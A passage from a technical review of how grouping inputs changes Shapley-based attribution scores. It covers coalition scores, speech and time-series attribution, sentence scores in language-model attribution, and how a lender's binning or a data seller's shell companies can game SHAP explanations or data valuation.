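Requiring a group's score to differ from the sum of its parts is too strong if taken literally. If a model simply adds up a weight for each word, Sampling and Occlusion gives every phrase exactly the sum of its words' scores. Any other score would imply an interaction that the model doesn't have. A more reasonable requirement would be only that a method allow a difference.

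Jin and colleagues tested their methods on film reviews in which people had rated the sentiment of every phrase. They correlated phrase scores with these ratings, and word scores with the coefficients of a linear model. BERT is a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and an LSTM is an older type of network.

| Method | Phrases, BERT | Phrases, LSTM | Words, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
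| Sampling and Occlusion | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Sampling and Contextual Decomposition | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| GradSHAP (additive) | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Agglomerative Contextual Decomposition | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Contextual Decomposition | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

Jin and colleagues developed the two sampling methods. The earlier Contextual Decomposition and its agglomerative version also give phrases their own scores, but they did worse than GradSHAP, which combines Integrated Gradients with SHAP. So phrase scores aren't better just because they can differ from the sum of the word scores. Sampling and Occlusion also did better than GradSHAP on single words, where there is nothing to add, so much of its advantage probably comes from sampling the context.

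The ratings also reflect how people understand a phrase, which may differ from how a model uses it. In a separate test, participants ranked explanations of the BERT model by how much each made them want to trust the model. They preferred Sampling and Occlusion to GradSHAP, but an explanation can increase trust without being accurate.

### Contribution and surplus

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) argues that the difference between a phrase's score and the sum of its words' scores should not be presented as the phrase's effect on the output. Its example is a film review that contains both "bad" and "awful". If each word alone lowers the output by 2 and both together lower it by 3, the interaction effect is $+1$, because the second word lowers the output by less than it would alone. A reader who saw $+1$ next to "bad, awful" would think that the pair raises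 the output.

Tsang and colleagues use the surplus only to detect which inputs interact. They score a group by the change in output when the group is present and every other input is at its baseline. In the notation used here, this score is $v(G)$, which is $-3$ for "bad, awful".

Tsang and colleagues still want some scores to add up. Under their Set Attribution axiom, if a model is a sum of functions of separate sets of inputs, each set should get the value of its own function. In $x_1x_2 + x_3$, for example, the pair $\{x_1, x_2\}$ gets $x_1x_2$ and the third input gets $x_3$. When interactions overlap, Tsang and colleagues merge the sets until none overlap. This would turn the toy model into a single group of three with a score of 2.5, which avoids the conflict over $\{x_1, x_2\}$ because the pair no longer has its own score. In a large model with many overlapping interactions, merging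 could leave very few groups.

### The coalition score

Zheng and colleagues say the conflict between the scores is unavoidable. They argue that methods should explain the mismatch instead of suppressing it, as the earlier method Faith-Shap does by fitting group values to the sums as closely as possible. The impossibility theorems support the first claim for scores that depend only on $v$, but Integrated Gradients is an exception.

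Their analysis uses two kinds of interaction. An AND interaction takes effect only when all its members are present, like the effects $I(T)$ used so far. An OR interaction takes effect as soon as any member is present. In "This movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective might be enough to make the model expect a bad review. With both kinds, the output is

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} I_{\text{and}}(T) + \sum_{T \cap S \neq \emptyset} I_{\text{or}}(T).$$

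There are many ways to split a model's output into AND and OR effects. Zheng and colleagues look for the split whose effects have the smallest sum of absolute values. They prove that the Shapley value divides both kinds of effect equally among the members of $T$, so one can write $J(T)$ for the sum of the AND and OR effects of $T$.

The coalition score of a group $G$ counts only interactions that contain the whole group, and takes the group's share of each:

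$$C(G) = \sum_{T \supseteq G} \frac{|G|}{|T|}\, J(T).$$

Suppose a tokenizer splits "raining cats and dogs" into five tokens, with "rain" and "-ing" separate, and the idiom affects the model's output only when all five are present. The group {rain, -ing} then gets two fifths of the idiom's effect. This share excludes any effect "rain" has by itself.

The sum of the members' Shapley values has two parts:

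$$\sum_{i \in G} \phi_i = \underbrace{C(G)}_{\text{shared}} + \underbrace{\sum_{T \cap G \neq \emptyset,\ T \not\supseteq G} \frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|}\, J(T)}_{\text{conflicting}}.$$

The shared part comes from interactions that use the group as a whole. The conflicting part comes from interactions that use some of its members without the others. For $\{x_1, x_2\}$ in the toy model, the shared part is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 6 = 4$ and the conflicting part is the $-3.5$ that $x_1$ contributes alone. They add up to the sum score of 0.5. (All examples here use AND effects only, unless they mention OR effects.)

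Zheng and colleagues checked this relation on neural networks and found errors of less than one part in a million. The relation is an identity that holds for any model, so the small errors are better evidence that their code is correct than that their theory is.

They define a conflict by comparing the members' scores with the group's score after a merge, but their theorem uses the coalition score instead. The two group scores can differ. For $\{x_2, x_3\}$, the coalition score is 4, the same as the sum score, so the conflicting part is zero, yet the pair still has an additivity gap of 1. A group with no conflict in their sense can therefore still fail the test for group additivity.

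### The ratios R, R′ and Q

Zheng and colleagues call a group faithful if the model mostly uses its members together, and they propose three ratios to measure this. For a member $i$, let $u_i$ be the part of its Shapley value that comes from interactions containing the whole group, and $r_i$ the rest:

$$u_i = \sum_{T \supseteq G} \frac{J(T)}{|T|}, \qquad r_i = \sum_{T \ni i,\ T \not\supseteq G} \frac{J(T)}{|T|}, \qquad R(i) = \frac{|u_i|}{|u_i| + |r_i|}.$$

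Positive and negative effects can cancel within $u_i$ or $r_i$. The ratio $R'$ prevents this by using the size of each effect, $A(T) = |I_{\text{and}}(T)| + |I_{\text{or}}(T)|$:

$$R'(i) = \frac{\sum_{T \supseteq G} A(T)/|T|}{\sum_{T \ni i} A(T)/|T|}.$$

$R$ and $R'$ can differ widely. In the model $6x_1x_2x_3 - 4x_1x_2 + x_1$, the first two terms contain both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_1$'s shares of those terms are 2 and $-2$. These shares cancel in $R$, so for $x_1$ as a member of $\{x_1, x_2\}$, $R$ is 0, while $R'$ is $4/5$.

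The third ratio describes the group as a whole:

$$Q(G) = \frac{\sum_{T \supseteq G} \frac{|G|}{|T|}\, A(T)}{\sum_{T \cap G \neq \emptyset} \frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|}\, A(T)}.$$

$Q$ is 1 if every interaction that includes any of the group's features includes all of them, and 0 if none does. In the toy model, $\{x_2, x_3\}$ has a $Q$ of 1. For $\{x_1, x_2\}$, $Q$ is $4/(4 + 3.5)$, or 0.53, because the model also uses $x_1$ alone.

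### Experiments on functions, text and images

For the first experiment, Zheng and colleagues needed models whose interactions were known, so they wrote 20 functions, each a weighted sum of products of inputs that were 0 or 1, and trained neural networks to reproduce them. They then computed the ratios for three types of group. In the slides for the paper, they define a purely faithful group as one that lies inside one product and shares no input with any other product. A partly faithful group also lies inside one product, but another product contains only some of its inputs. An unfaithful group does not lie inside any product.

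| Type of group | Mean $R$ | Mean $R'$ | Mean $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely faithful | 0.944 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Partly faithful | 0.471 | 0.608 | 0.590 |
| Purely unfaithful | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

If the networks were perfect, the ratios would by definition be 1 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row. The experiment therefore shows that the networks learned the functions well and that the procedure can recover their structure. It does not test whether faithful groups have equal sum and merged scores. Under the Shapley value, a faithful group of two or more inputs always has a gap if it lies in a product with at least one input from outside the group.

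For text, Zheng and colleagues used two language models, BERT-large and LLaMA, fine-tuned on film reviews. They chose ten words per sentence as inputs and compared random groups of these words with groups that made sense to people. The phrase "mesmerizing performances" had a $Q$ of 0.743 on BERT-large and 0.746 on LLaMA. The group "rivaling blair", from a different sentence, split the film title "Blair Witch" and had a $Q$ of only 0.425 on BERT-large.

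The contrast is in the expected direction, but a $Q$ of 0.425 is hard to interpret without a reference point. If all interactions among a model's ten inputs were equally strong, any pair would have a $Q$ of 0.445 and any group of three would have 0.20. "Rivaling blair" is thus about as faithful as a pair in a model with no preferred groups. These values also show that $Q$ is comparable only between groups of the same size. Real networks have a few strong interactions and many weak ones, according to Zheng and colleagues, so random groups from the same sentence would make a better reference.

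The reported figures are also inconsistent with the formulas. $Q$ is defined as a weighted average of the members' $R'$ values, so it must lie between them. For "mesmerizing performances" on BERT-large, the $R'$ values are 0.682 and 0.685, but the reported $Q$ is 0.743. On LLaMA, they are 0.652 and 0.739, and $Q$ is again higher than both. At least one of the ratios must come from a different calculation or contain an error. The discrepancy is too small to remove the contrast with "rivaling blair".

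The image tests used two networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-20, on handwritten digits and small photographs. Zheng and colleagues divided each image into a grid and chose ten regions as inputs. Regions that formed a recognisable part, such as the head of a horse, had high ratios, and random sets had low ones. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the ratios would pick out the right group.

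### Shapes in the game of Go

Go players call standard arrangements of stones shapes. Zheng and colleagues used the coalition score to measure how much such shapes contribute to the evaluation of a position by KataGo, a program that plays Go better than people do. They had it play 40 moves against itself, then asked professional players to select five white and five black stones. These ten stones were the inputs, and the others stayed on the board as a fixed background. The value function was the value network's log-odds of a white win, corrected for the numbers of white and black stones present.

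Zheng and colleagues scored classical shapes that professionals had marked, as well as the sets of stones with the strongest interactions. Five expert players then compared the network's groups with their own intuition. The players advised leaving out groups of more than six stones, whose effects were often negligible and probably noise. Some of the remaining groups did not match human intuition. The researchers suggest that people judge a position by looking a few moves ahead, while the network has learned patterns from a great many games. The experts reported learning something new from these groups, though no test showed that it improved their play.

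A positive coalition score doesn't show that a shape helps White, though Zheng and colleagues read it that way. The score leaves out what individual stones and smaller sets contribute. If the $-3.5$ in the toy model were $-10$, the coalition score of $\{x_1, x_2\}$ would still be 4, but removing the pair would raise the output from $-4$ to 0.

### A test on two independent inputs

In the additive model $v = x_1 + x_2$, each input has a Shapley value of 1 when both are present, and the merged pair has a value of 2, their sum. However, the pair's coalition score is 0. No interaction contains both inputs, so the whole sum score falls into the conflicting part, and $R$, $R'$ and $Q$ are all 0.

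This pair satisfies group additivity perfectly, so a user can safely add the two scores. It is also completely unfaithful by the standard of Zheng and colleagues, which means that the model never uses the two inputs as a unit.

Users could be surprised that a group's coalition score is 0 if the group contains even one input that the model ignores. Adding an ignored word to "mesmerizing performances" would make the phrase's coalition score 0 but leave its merged score unchanged.

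OR effects complicate the result, because the same model has a second description:

$$x_1 + x_2 = (x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) + x_1x_2.$$

If only one input is present, the OR term gives 1 and the product gives 0. If both are present, each term gives 1. Like the first description, this one uses two effects of size 1, so the two tie in the search for the smallest total size. In the second description, both effects contain the whole pair, so the coalition score is 2 and $Q$ is 1. The verdict on whether the model uses the pair as a unit can therefore depend on how the search breaks the tie. The sum score and the merged score are 2 under either description.

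### Which question each score answers

Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish a group's joint influence, which is its contribution as a whole, from its interaction influence, which measures synergy or redundancy among its members. *GRANITE* (2026) adopts the same distinction and recommends joint influence for features that people naturally interpret together, such as genetic or sensor data. The merged score measures joint influence, while the coalition score is closer to interaction influence because it excludes everything the members contribute separately.

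The table gives six scores for the pair $\{x_1, x_2\}$, first in the toy model and then in $x_1 + x_2$. The coalition scores use only AND effects.

| Score | Question it answers | Toy model | $x_1 + x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of Shapley values | How much credit do the members get as separate inputs? | 0.5 | 2 |
| Merged Shapley value | How much credit does the group get as one input? | −0.5 | 2 |
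| $v(G)$, the group alone | What does the group do when everything else is masked? | −3.5 | 2 |
| Removal effect | How far does the output fall without the group? | 2.5 | 2 |
| Interaction effect $I(G)$ | What does the complete group add beyond all its smaller parts? | 0 | 0 |
| Coalition score $C(G)$ | How much credit comes from interactions that need the whole group? | 4 | 0 |

In $x_1 + x_2$, the first four scores agree because nothing interacts. In the toy model, all six differ.

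## How the choice of units changes explanations in practice

Speech models often receive sound as 16,000 numbers per second, so a word that lasts 0.3 seconds is a group of 4,800 inputs. One can measure how much the word mattered by scoring small pieces of sound and combining the scores, or by masking the whole word at once. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) compares these two approaches.

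### Masking whole words in speech

Shen and colleagues took wav2vec2, a model that had already learned general patterns of speech, and trained it further for three tasks: recognising a speaker's gender, identifying one of 40 speakers, and identifying the action, object and location in a spoken command. For each task they trained the model with nine random seeds, and average accuracy was at least 99%.

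They reasoned that versions this similar should rely on the same parts of a recording, so a reliable attribution method should highlight the same parts in each. For two versions $i$ and $j$ with attribution scores $A_i$ and $A_j$, they measured

$$\text{agreement}(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{|\text{top}(A_i)_n \cap \text{top}(A_j)_n|}{|\text{top}(A_i)_n|},$$

where $N$ is the number of recordings and $\text{top}$ picks the 20% of units with the highest scores. Nine versions give 36 pairs to compare. Two unrelated rankings would share about 20% of their top units.

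With the smallest units, agreement was mostly below 0.6, and LIME was often barely above chance. Integrated Gradients generally did best. Shen and colleagues then gave each word the average score of its pieces. Agreement on the command tasks still never exceeded 0.6, although they had expected averaging to smooth out the noise. When they instead scored whole words by replacing them with silence, agreement on the command tasks was much higher, though lower for the location than for the action or object. Both approaches rank the same words, so the number of units can't explain the improvement.

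Shen and colleagues suggest that the small pieces are so redundant that each has only a tiny, noisy effect. Occlusion, one of the methods they used, can then give every piece a score of zero, as it can with duplicate inputs. The average and sum of those scores would also be zero, even though silencing the whole word removes its entire effect.

For gender and speaker identity, no combination of method and unit was consistently reliable. A voice is recognisable throughout a recording, so different versions of the model may rely on different words. Low agreement could then reflect a real difference between the models rather than a fault in the method. High agreement doesn't show that the scores are right either, because a method that always highlighted the first word would produce perfect agreement. The measure also ignores the size of the scores, so it doesn't test whether a word's score equals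 the sum of its pieces' scores.

### Spreading a segment's score over time points

Some researchers instead need to convert scores for large units into scores for small ones. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, explained models that classify series of measurements, such as hand movements or the brightness of a star. The longest series had 4,767 points, too many to compute a Shapley value for each, so they cut each series into segments and scored those. But the tests they used to judge the explanations require a score for every point.

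One solution is to copy the segment's score $\phi_S$ to each of its $|S|$ points. The points' scores then add up to $|S|\,\phi_S$, which is too large unless the segment has only one point. Papadeas and colleagues propose dividing the score instead:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\phi_S}{|S|}, \qquad \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = \phi_S.$$

Suppose a segment of 10 points scores 2 and a segment of 100 points scores 5, for a true total of 7. If each segment's score is copied to all its points, the total becomes 520, and each point in the long segment scores higher than each point in the short one. If each score is instead divided equally among the segment's points, the total stays at 7, but the order reverses, with each point scoring 0.2 in the short segment and 0.05 in the long one.

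They tried both rules with eight ways of segmenting the series, four classifiers and five datasets. Their tests replaced points in order of score and recorded how the prediction changed. Division improved the results in most cases, especially for datasets and segmentation methods that produced segments of very uneven length. It made almost no difference when the segments were equal in length.

The improvement more likely comes from how the tests count replaced points than from the restored total, which Papadeas and colleagues credit. The tests depend only on the sign and order of the scores, so multiplying every divided score by 1,000 would make the total wrong without changing the results. Because the tests count how many points have been replaced, they favor ranking points by score per point. Dividing a segment's score among its points produces that ranking, while copying the full score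 to each point doesn't. When segments are the same size, division shrinks all scores by the same factor and doesn't change their order.

Dividing a segment's score evenly among its points also assumes that every point matters equally. If one spike in a heartbeat drives the prediction, each flat point in the same segment gets as much credit as each point in the spike. The points' scores add up to the segment's score by construction, so their sum provides no evidence about the Shapley values of individual points.

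Cutting a series into segments of equal length usually did as well as the more elaborate methods, or better. The choice of test sometimes mattered more than the choice of segments. For one classifier on one set of hand movements, a baseline of zeros scored better on one test, while the average of the training data scored better on the other.

### Sums, averages and maxima in work on language models

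People who ask which part of a document led a language model to its answer usually want a sentence or a passage. Methods that score tokens must combine the scores, and recent papers do this in different ways.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores a sentence in a document by adding up the scores of its tokens. For each token in the answer, the method looks for the document tokens whose preceding words most resemble the words before that answer token. In the version tested, a set of document tokens has value 1 if the closest match in the set is the same token as the one in the answer, and 0 otherwise. Each document token's score is its Shapley value in this game, summed over the tokens of the answer.

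Only the sum over answer tokens follows from Shapley's additivity axiom, because each answer token defines its own game. Summing over a sentence's tokens adds the scores of different players. Suppose the closest match in the document is a wrong token, and the next two are correct and belong to the same sentence. The three Shapley values are $-2/3$, $1/3$ and $1/3$, so the sentence's sum score is $2/3$. If the two correct tokens enter together, their merged score is $1/2$.

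Xiao and colleagues compared their method with ContextCite, which removes whole sentences at random and fits a linear model to the effects. On questions about Wikipedia pages, they checked the five highest-ranked sentences against the correct source. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.417 for their summed token scores and 0.412 for ContextCite with 256 samples. On news summaries written by a Llama model, they measured how much less likely the summary became after they deleted the sentences each method selected. The log-probability fell by 1.01 for the summed scores and by 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 samples, though ContextCite is designed to do well on that measure. Neither unit was clearly better, and the two methods differ in much more than their units.

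In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) trace how an answer depends on the prompt, both directly and through sentences the model wrote along the way. For each pair of sentences, they average the scores between all tokens of one and all tokens of the other. If the attribution method works by masking, they mask whole sentences instead.

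*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) studies conversations in which a model answers after several turns of dialogue and tool use. It scores sentences and gives each turn its highest sentence score.

These rules can rank the same passages differently. Suppose passage A has two pieces that score 4 and $-1$, and passage B has four pieces that score 1 each:

| Rule | Passage A | Passage B | Higher score |
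|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 4 | B |
| Average | 1.5 | 1 | A |
| Highest piece | 4 | 1 | A |

Scoring the whole passage at once is a fourth option, but its result can't be worked out from the pieces' scores.

Additivity concerns sums, so comparing an average with a merged score doesn't test it. If the number of pieces is known, multiplying the average by it recovers the sum. That no longer works after the next step in Walker and Ewetz's method, which sets negative averages to zero and rescales the rest so that the scores leading to each generated sentence total 1. Because the rescaling would produce this total for any model, it doesn't show that the scores satisfy efficiency.

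Averaging and then rescaling also makes the result depend on punctuation. If an answer depends directly on two prompt sentences with equal averages, each gets half the credit. If a full stop then splits the first sentence into two sentences that each keep its average, each of the three sentences gets a third, so the words of the original first sentence now get two thirds in total.

Walker and Ewetz discard the signs and sizes of scores because their method multiplies scores along chains of sentences, and products of raw scores can grow very large or keep changing sign. They therefore ban negative scores and rescale. With one masking method on the Qwen 3 8B model, their test score, where lower is better, was 0.186 with both restrictions and 0.214 with neither. With another method, the ban alone did slightly better than both restrictions together, 0.346 against 0.351, so the case for rescaling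 is less consistent than they suggest.

Tang and colleagues use the scores only to choose which earlier turns to examine next, so the scores don't need to add up. Their tracing method found 82–94% of the original sources, compared with 11–38% for a single pass. Both methods scored each turn by its highest-scoring sentence, so the improvement came from the tracing.

### Choosing bins to make age look unimportant

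If units affect explanations, someone can choose the units to get a convenient explanation. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, showed how to do this with SHAP. They trained a gradient-boosting model, using XGBoost, to predict whether people in Virginia earned more than $50,000 a year. The model used exact ages. Without changing the model, they then sorted the ages into bins and replaced each age with a typical age from its bin, but only in the data given to the explainer.

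For one person, age had a score of 0.99 and ranked first among the reasons for the prediction. With 12 bins of equal width, its score fell to 0.37 and its rank to fifth.

Hwang and colleagues also used an automated search to find bins that would push age as far down the ranking as possible. They required the explanations to match the model's decisions at least as often as explanations based on equal-width bins did. An explanation counted as a match if its scores added up to the same yes-or-no decision as the model's. With two bins, 88.6% of the explanations matched, compared with 94.6% for seven bins. The search mostly pushed age lower than equal-width bins could.

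Race can't be sorted into numerical bins, so its categories were merged instead. On a second dataset, about public health insurance, putting White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero, and 98% of the explanations still matched the decisions.

A linear model makes the mechanism easy to follow. Suppose a model adds 0.1 for each year of age, and the reference data contain four people aged 30, 40, 50 and 60. The average age is 45. If each bin's stand-in is the average age of its members, the 30-year-old's explanation changes as follows:

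| Bins | Stand-in for age 30 | Score for age |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | −1.5 |
| 30–40 and 50–60 | 35 | −1.0 |
| 30–50 and 60 | 40 | −0.5 |

If income's score is $-0.8$, age is the main reason in the first two rows but not in the third. Someone could make age look unimportant by choosing a bin whose stand-in is close to the average.

Binning merges values of one input and leaves the number of inputs unchanged, so a test of group additivity cannot detect it. The linear model has no interactions, and its sum scores equal its merged scores for every group in all three rows. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) proves that, for KernelSHAP, explaining a fixed model through bins gives exactly the same scores as explaining the original model for a binned person against binned reference data. The explanation in the last row therefore actually describes a 40-year-old.

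### Why another study found stable rankings

Patel repeated the experiment with a random forest trained on an older US census dataset, and compared SHAP with LIME. Patel used both methods to explain the predictions for 120 people, first with exact ages and then with ages grouped into three, five or ten bins of either equal width or roughly equal numbers of people. Patel ran each explanation several times with new random seeds to measure how much the scores vary when nothing else changes.

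| Result | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Binnings that changed age's score more than a new seed did | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Median change in age's share of all scores, three equal-width bins | 5.16% | 1.15% |
| People for whom age changed rank, three equal-width bins | 80% | 62% |
| Lowest median rank correlation in any binning | 0.979 | 0.986 |

For the typical person, the three most important features stayed the same under every binning. Patel concludes that binning changes the size of SHAP scores but barely affects their ranking, which seems to contradict Hwang and colleagues.

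Part of the contrast arises because Patel's correlation covers all 12 features, so moving one of them has little effect on it. If age swaps places with its neighbour, the correlation is 0.993, and if it moves two places, the correlation is 0.979, the lowest median in the table. Even a fall from first to fifth, as in Hwang and colleagues' example, would give 0.930. A high correlation can therefore hide a change that matters a great deal to someone who wants to know about age.

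The studies also chose their bins and cases differently. Patel fixed the bins in advance and reported the median result across people, while Hwang and colleagues searched for bins that would lower age's rank and used a striking case to illustrate the effect. A median gives little information about the worst cases, which a dishonest lender would exploit.

Hwang and colleagues found their largest shifts, of up to 20 places, when they retrained the model on the binned ages in a separate experiment. Their income dataset has only eight features, so a shift of 20 places is possible only if the ranking counts one-hot columns separately. Patel kept each category whole, so features had far fewer places to move. The datasets and models also differ, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes.

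LIME's smaller response doesn't necessarily make it safer. Patel offers three possible reasons for it. First, SHAP scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so any change in that difference must change at least one feature's score, while LIME can absorb it in the constant term of its linear model. Second, LIME fits a straight line to what is now a step function, which may smooth out the steps. Third, LIME's scores vary more from run to run, so a real effect is harder to see. Patel also had to turn off LIME's default sorting of numerical inputs into four bins, which would have binned the "exact" ages too.

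### Splitting a dataset among shell companies

Data buyers can also use group scores to set payments. In data valuation, the players are pieces of training data instead of a model's inputs, and the value of a set is how well a model performs after training on it. If several companies supply data, a buyer might treat each company as one player and pay it based on its Shapley value.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* that a company can then earn more by splitting its data among subsidiaries, which they call a shell company attack. Suppose company A owns one batch of data and company B owns two, and all three batches are equally useful. Training on one batch gives a performance of 60, on two 80 and on three 90.

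| Players | A | B in total |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 35 | 55 |
| A and two subsidiaries of B | 30 | 60 |

B gains 5 and A loses 5, although B supplies no new data. This gain is the additivity gap for B's two batches. It equals one sixth of the three-way interaction effect among the three batches, which is $90 - 3 \times 80 + 3 \times 60 = 30$.

Lee and colleagues give a condition under which splitting pays on average. Let $g(s)$ be the expected gain in performance from adding one more data point to $s$ others. The condition is

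$$g(s) + g(s+2) > 2\,g(s+1).$$

This holds when extra data helps less and less and that decline in benefit slows down, as is common in machine learning. It is a condition on a third difference of performance, like the one Segal used to decide whether two players gain by merging.

Their defence is to pay each company the sum of its data points' individual Shapley values. In the example, if each batch counts as one data point, A gets 30 and B gets 60 however B organises itself. They prove that this is the only rule that satisfies group versions of Shapley's four axioms and a fifth, faithfulness, which requires that a group's value not depend on how the other data are divided.

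The proof starts with every data point as its own group, in which case the axioms give each point its Shapley value. Suppose some points then form a group $S$ while the rest stay separate. The separate points keep their values by faithfulness, so by efficiency $S$ gets the remainder, which is the sum of its members' Shapley values. Faithfulness then extends this result to every other way of grouping the remaining points.

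This doesn't contradict the theorem that no rule can be efficient, give useless players nothing and be immune to mergers. The theorem covers rules that use only the merged game, while Lee and colleagues' rule also uses the performance of models trained on parts of a company's data, which takes more computation. For groups that make up a fixed share of the data, the number of training runs their approximation needs grows only slightly faster than the number of data points. Estimating each point's value separately and adding the results would take a number of runs that grows roughly with the square of the number of points.

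The defence works only while the dataset stays the same. An owner who adds copies of existing data changes the list of players, which Lee and colleagues treat as a different attack.

Amoukou and colleagues reject summing scores across the columns of an encoded category, while Lee and colleagues consider summing the only fair rule for data owners. The two positions are compatible because a data point such as a photograph exists before anyone forms a company to hold it, whereas a programmer decides how many columns a category has. Summing protects against regrouping only if the smallest units are fixed beforehand, and the developer often fixes them for model inputs.

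### Reasons for a refused loan

Hwang and colleagues introduce their attack with an imaginary lender. Ann, aged 30, is wrongly refused a loan, and SHAP gives her age as an important reason. The lender fears a lawsuit, so it recalculates the explanation with only two age groups, under 50 and 50 or over. Few of its customers are 30 but many are under 50, so age now seems to matter much less, even though the model and the decision haven't changed.

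A lender can change how important an input looks without using bins. Suppose age, income and debt together lower an applicant's score by 6, and none of them has any effect without the other two. As three separate inputs, each has a Shapley value of $-2$. If income and debt are combined into one input called "finances", age gets $-3$. A lender that wants age to look less important can therefore list income and debt separately.

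The units can change the stated reasons even when scores add up perfectly. Suppose a model has no interactions, and a lender gives each rejected applicant the two main reasons. The model records late payments in three columns:

| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| Low income | −1.5 |
| High debt | −1.2 |
| Late payments, last year | −0.9 |
| Late payments, two years ago | −0.8 |
| Late payments, earlier | −0.7 |

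If the lender scores each column separately, the two main reasons are income and debt. If it scores the three late-payment columns as one group, late payments get $-2.4$ and become the main reason. If it averages those three columns instead, late payments get $-0.8$ and come last. An applicant who receives the first list might try to pay off debt when a better payment record would help more. The same problem can arise with any short list of reasons, such as an explanation for refusing someone a job or medical treatment.

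An outside auditor may not be able to spot such choices. In the attack Hwang and colleagues describe, the auditor gets data the lender has already processed and can run the model but not see how it works. With the original records, the auditor could recalculate the scores for exact ages. Checking only that the scores lead to the right decision is a much weaker test, because explanations that hide the effect of age usually pass.

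Checking the scores' total against the exact prediction is stricter than checking only the predicted class, but it could still miss much of the change in individual scores. With three equal-width bins, Patel found a median change of 0.0215 in age's SHAP score and 0.0052 in the predicted probability. For 94% of people, age's score changed by more than random variation would normally explain, while the predicted class stayed the same.

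Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover data preparation as well as the model. Patel similarly argues that an explanation should come with a record of how its inputs were prepared. For a loan decision, that record would have to include the bins, the merged categories and the rule for combining columns. A lender that fixes these before calculating any scores has less room to choose a convenient explanation afterwards.

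## Choosing groups so that scores agree

The groups so far were based on meaning, such as words and image patches, or on how a programmer encoded the data. One can also derive groups from the model by merging inputs that interact until no important interactions remain between groups.

### Groups without interactions across their borders

Suppose we split the inputs into groups $G_1, \dots, G_k$ so that every interaction effect lies within one group. The value function is then a sum of separate functions, one for each group. Under conditional masking, the groupShapley conditions guarantee this form. With a fixed baseline, the value function has this form whenever the model itself is a sum of functions that each depend on only one group.

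A group then changes the output by $v(G_i)$, whichever other groups are present. The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and occlusion are all computed from these changes, so each gives the group, treated as one unit, a score of $v(G_i)$. Integrated Gradients gives the same score because it satisfies efficiency on each group's function.

Sivill and Flach (2023) built an attribution method on this idea in *Shapley Sets*. In their example, the model is $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, all inputs are 1 and all baselines are 0, so the Shapley value gives each input 1. Sivill and Flach object that changing $x_2$ or $x_3$ has twice the effect of changing $x_1$, so they give 1 to $x_1$ and 2 to the pair $\{x_2, x_3\}$.

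To find the groups, their algorithm tests one input against all the others at once. If the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by more than a threshold, it splits the others in half and tests each half. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of inputs, but the halving can miss interactions. In the toy model $-3.5x_1 + 6x_1x_2x_3$, testing $x_1$ against $x_2$ and $x_3$ together reveals an interaction of 6, but testing it against each one alone reveals none, so the algorithm leaves $x_1$ in a group of its own. Sivill and Flach reduce this problem by drawing the stand-in values at random from the data for each test. When the stand-in for $x_3$ is already 1, the test detects the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

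*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* (Laberge and Ahmad, 2026) proves that interactions between feature groups cause attribution methods to give different scores and faithfulness metrics to rank different methods as best. These metrics grade an explanation by how well it predicts the model's response to masking. Without interactions between groups, a single explanation is optimal on all the metrics the paper considers.

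The toy model has both kinds of disagreement. The table grades three sets of scores by their total squared error in predicting what happens when one input is removed from the complete set, or added to the fully masked one:

| Rule | Scores | Error for removals | Error for additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input alone | −3.5, 0, 0 | 108 | 0 |
| Shapley value | −1.5, 2, 2 | 48 | 12 |
| Occlusion | 2.5, 6, 6 | 0 | 108 |

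A user who tests by removing inputs would choose occlusion, and one who tests by adding them would score each input alone. Comparing these metrics cannot show which rule is better, because the rule that does best on each metric is the one that treats the three-way interaction as that metric does.

### Merging the inputs of the toy model

Now treat each group as one unit. By symmetry, merging $x_1$ with $x_3$ gives the same result as merging it with $x_2$.

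| Groups | Each group alone | Shapley value | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{x_1\}, \{x_2\}, \{x_3\}$ | −3.5, 0, 0 | −1.5, 2, 2 | 2.5, 6, 6 |
| $\{x_1, x_2\}, \{x_3\}$ | −3.5, 0 | −0.5, 3 | 2.5, 6 |
| $\{x_1\}, \{x_2, x_3\}$ | −3.5, 0 | −0.5, 3 | 2.5, 6 |
| $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$ | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The rules agree only when all three inputs form a single group, which is also the only merged group without an additivity gap under the Shapley value. With this grouping, the explanation is only that the inputs together raised the output by 2.5. It omits the $-3.5$ that $x_1$ contributes alone and the fact that $x_2$ and $x_3$ do nothing without $x_1$.

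The right grouping depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1 for $x_1$, the only interaction left is between $x_2$ and $x_3$. The groups $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$ then score 0 and 6 under every rule, and the explanation keeps some detail.

### The AGREED algorithm

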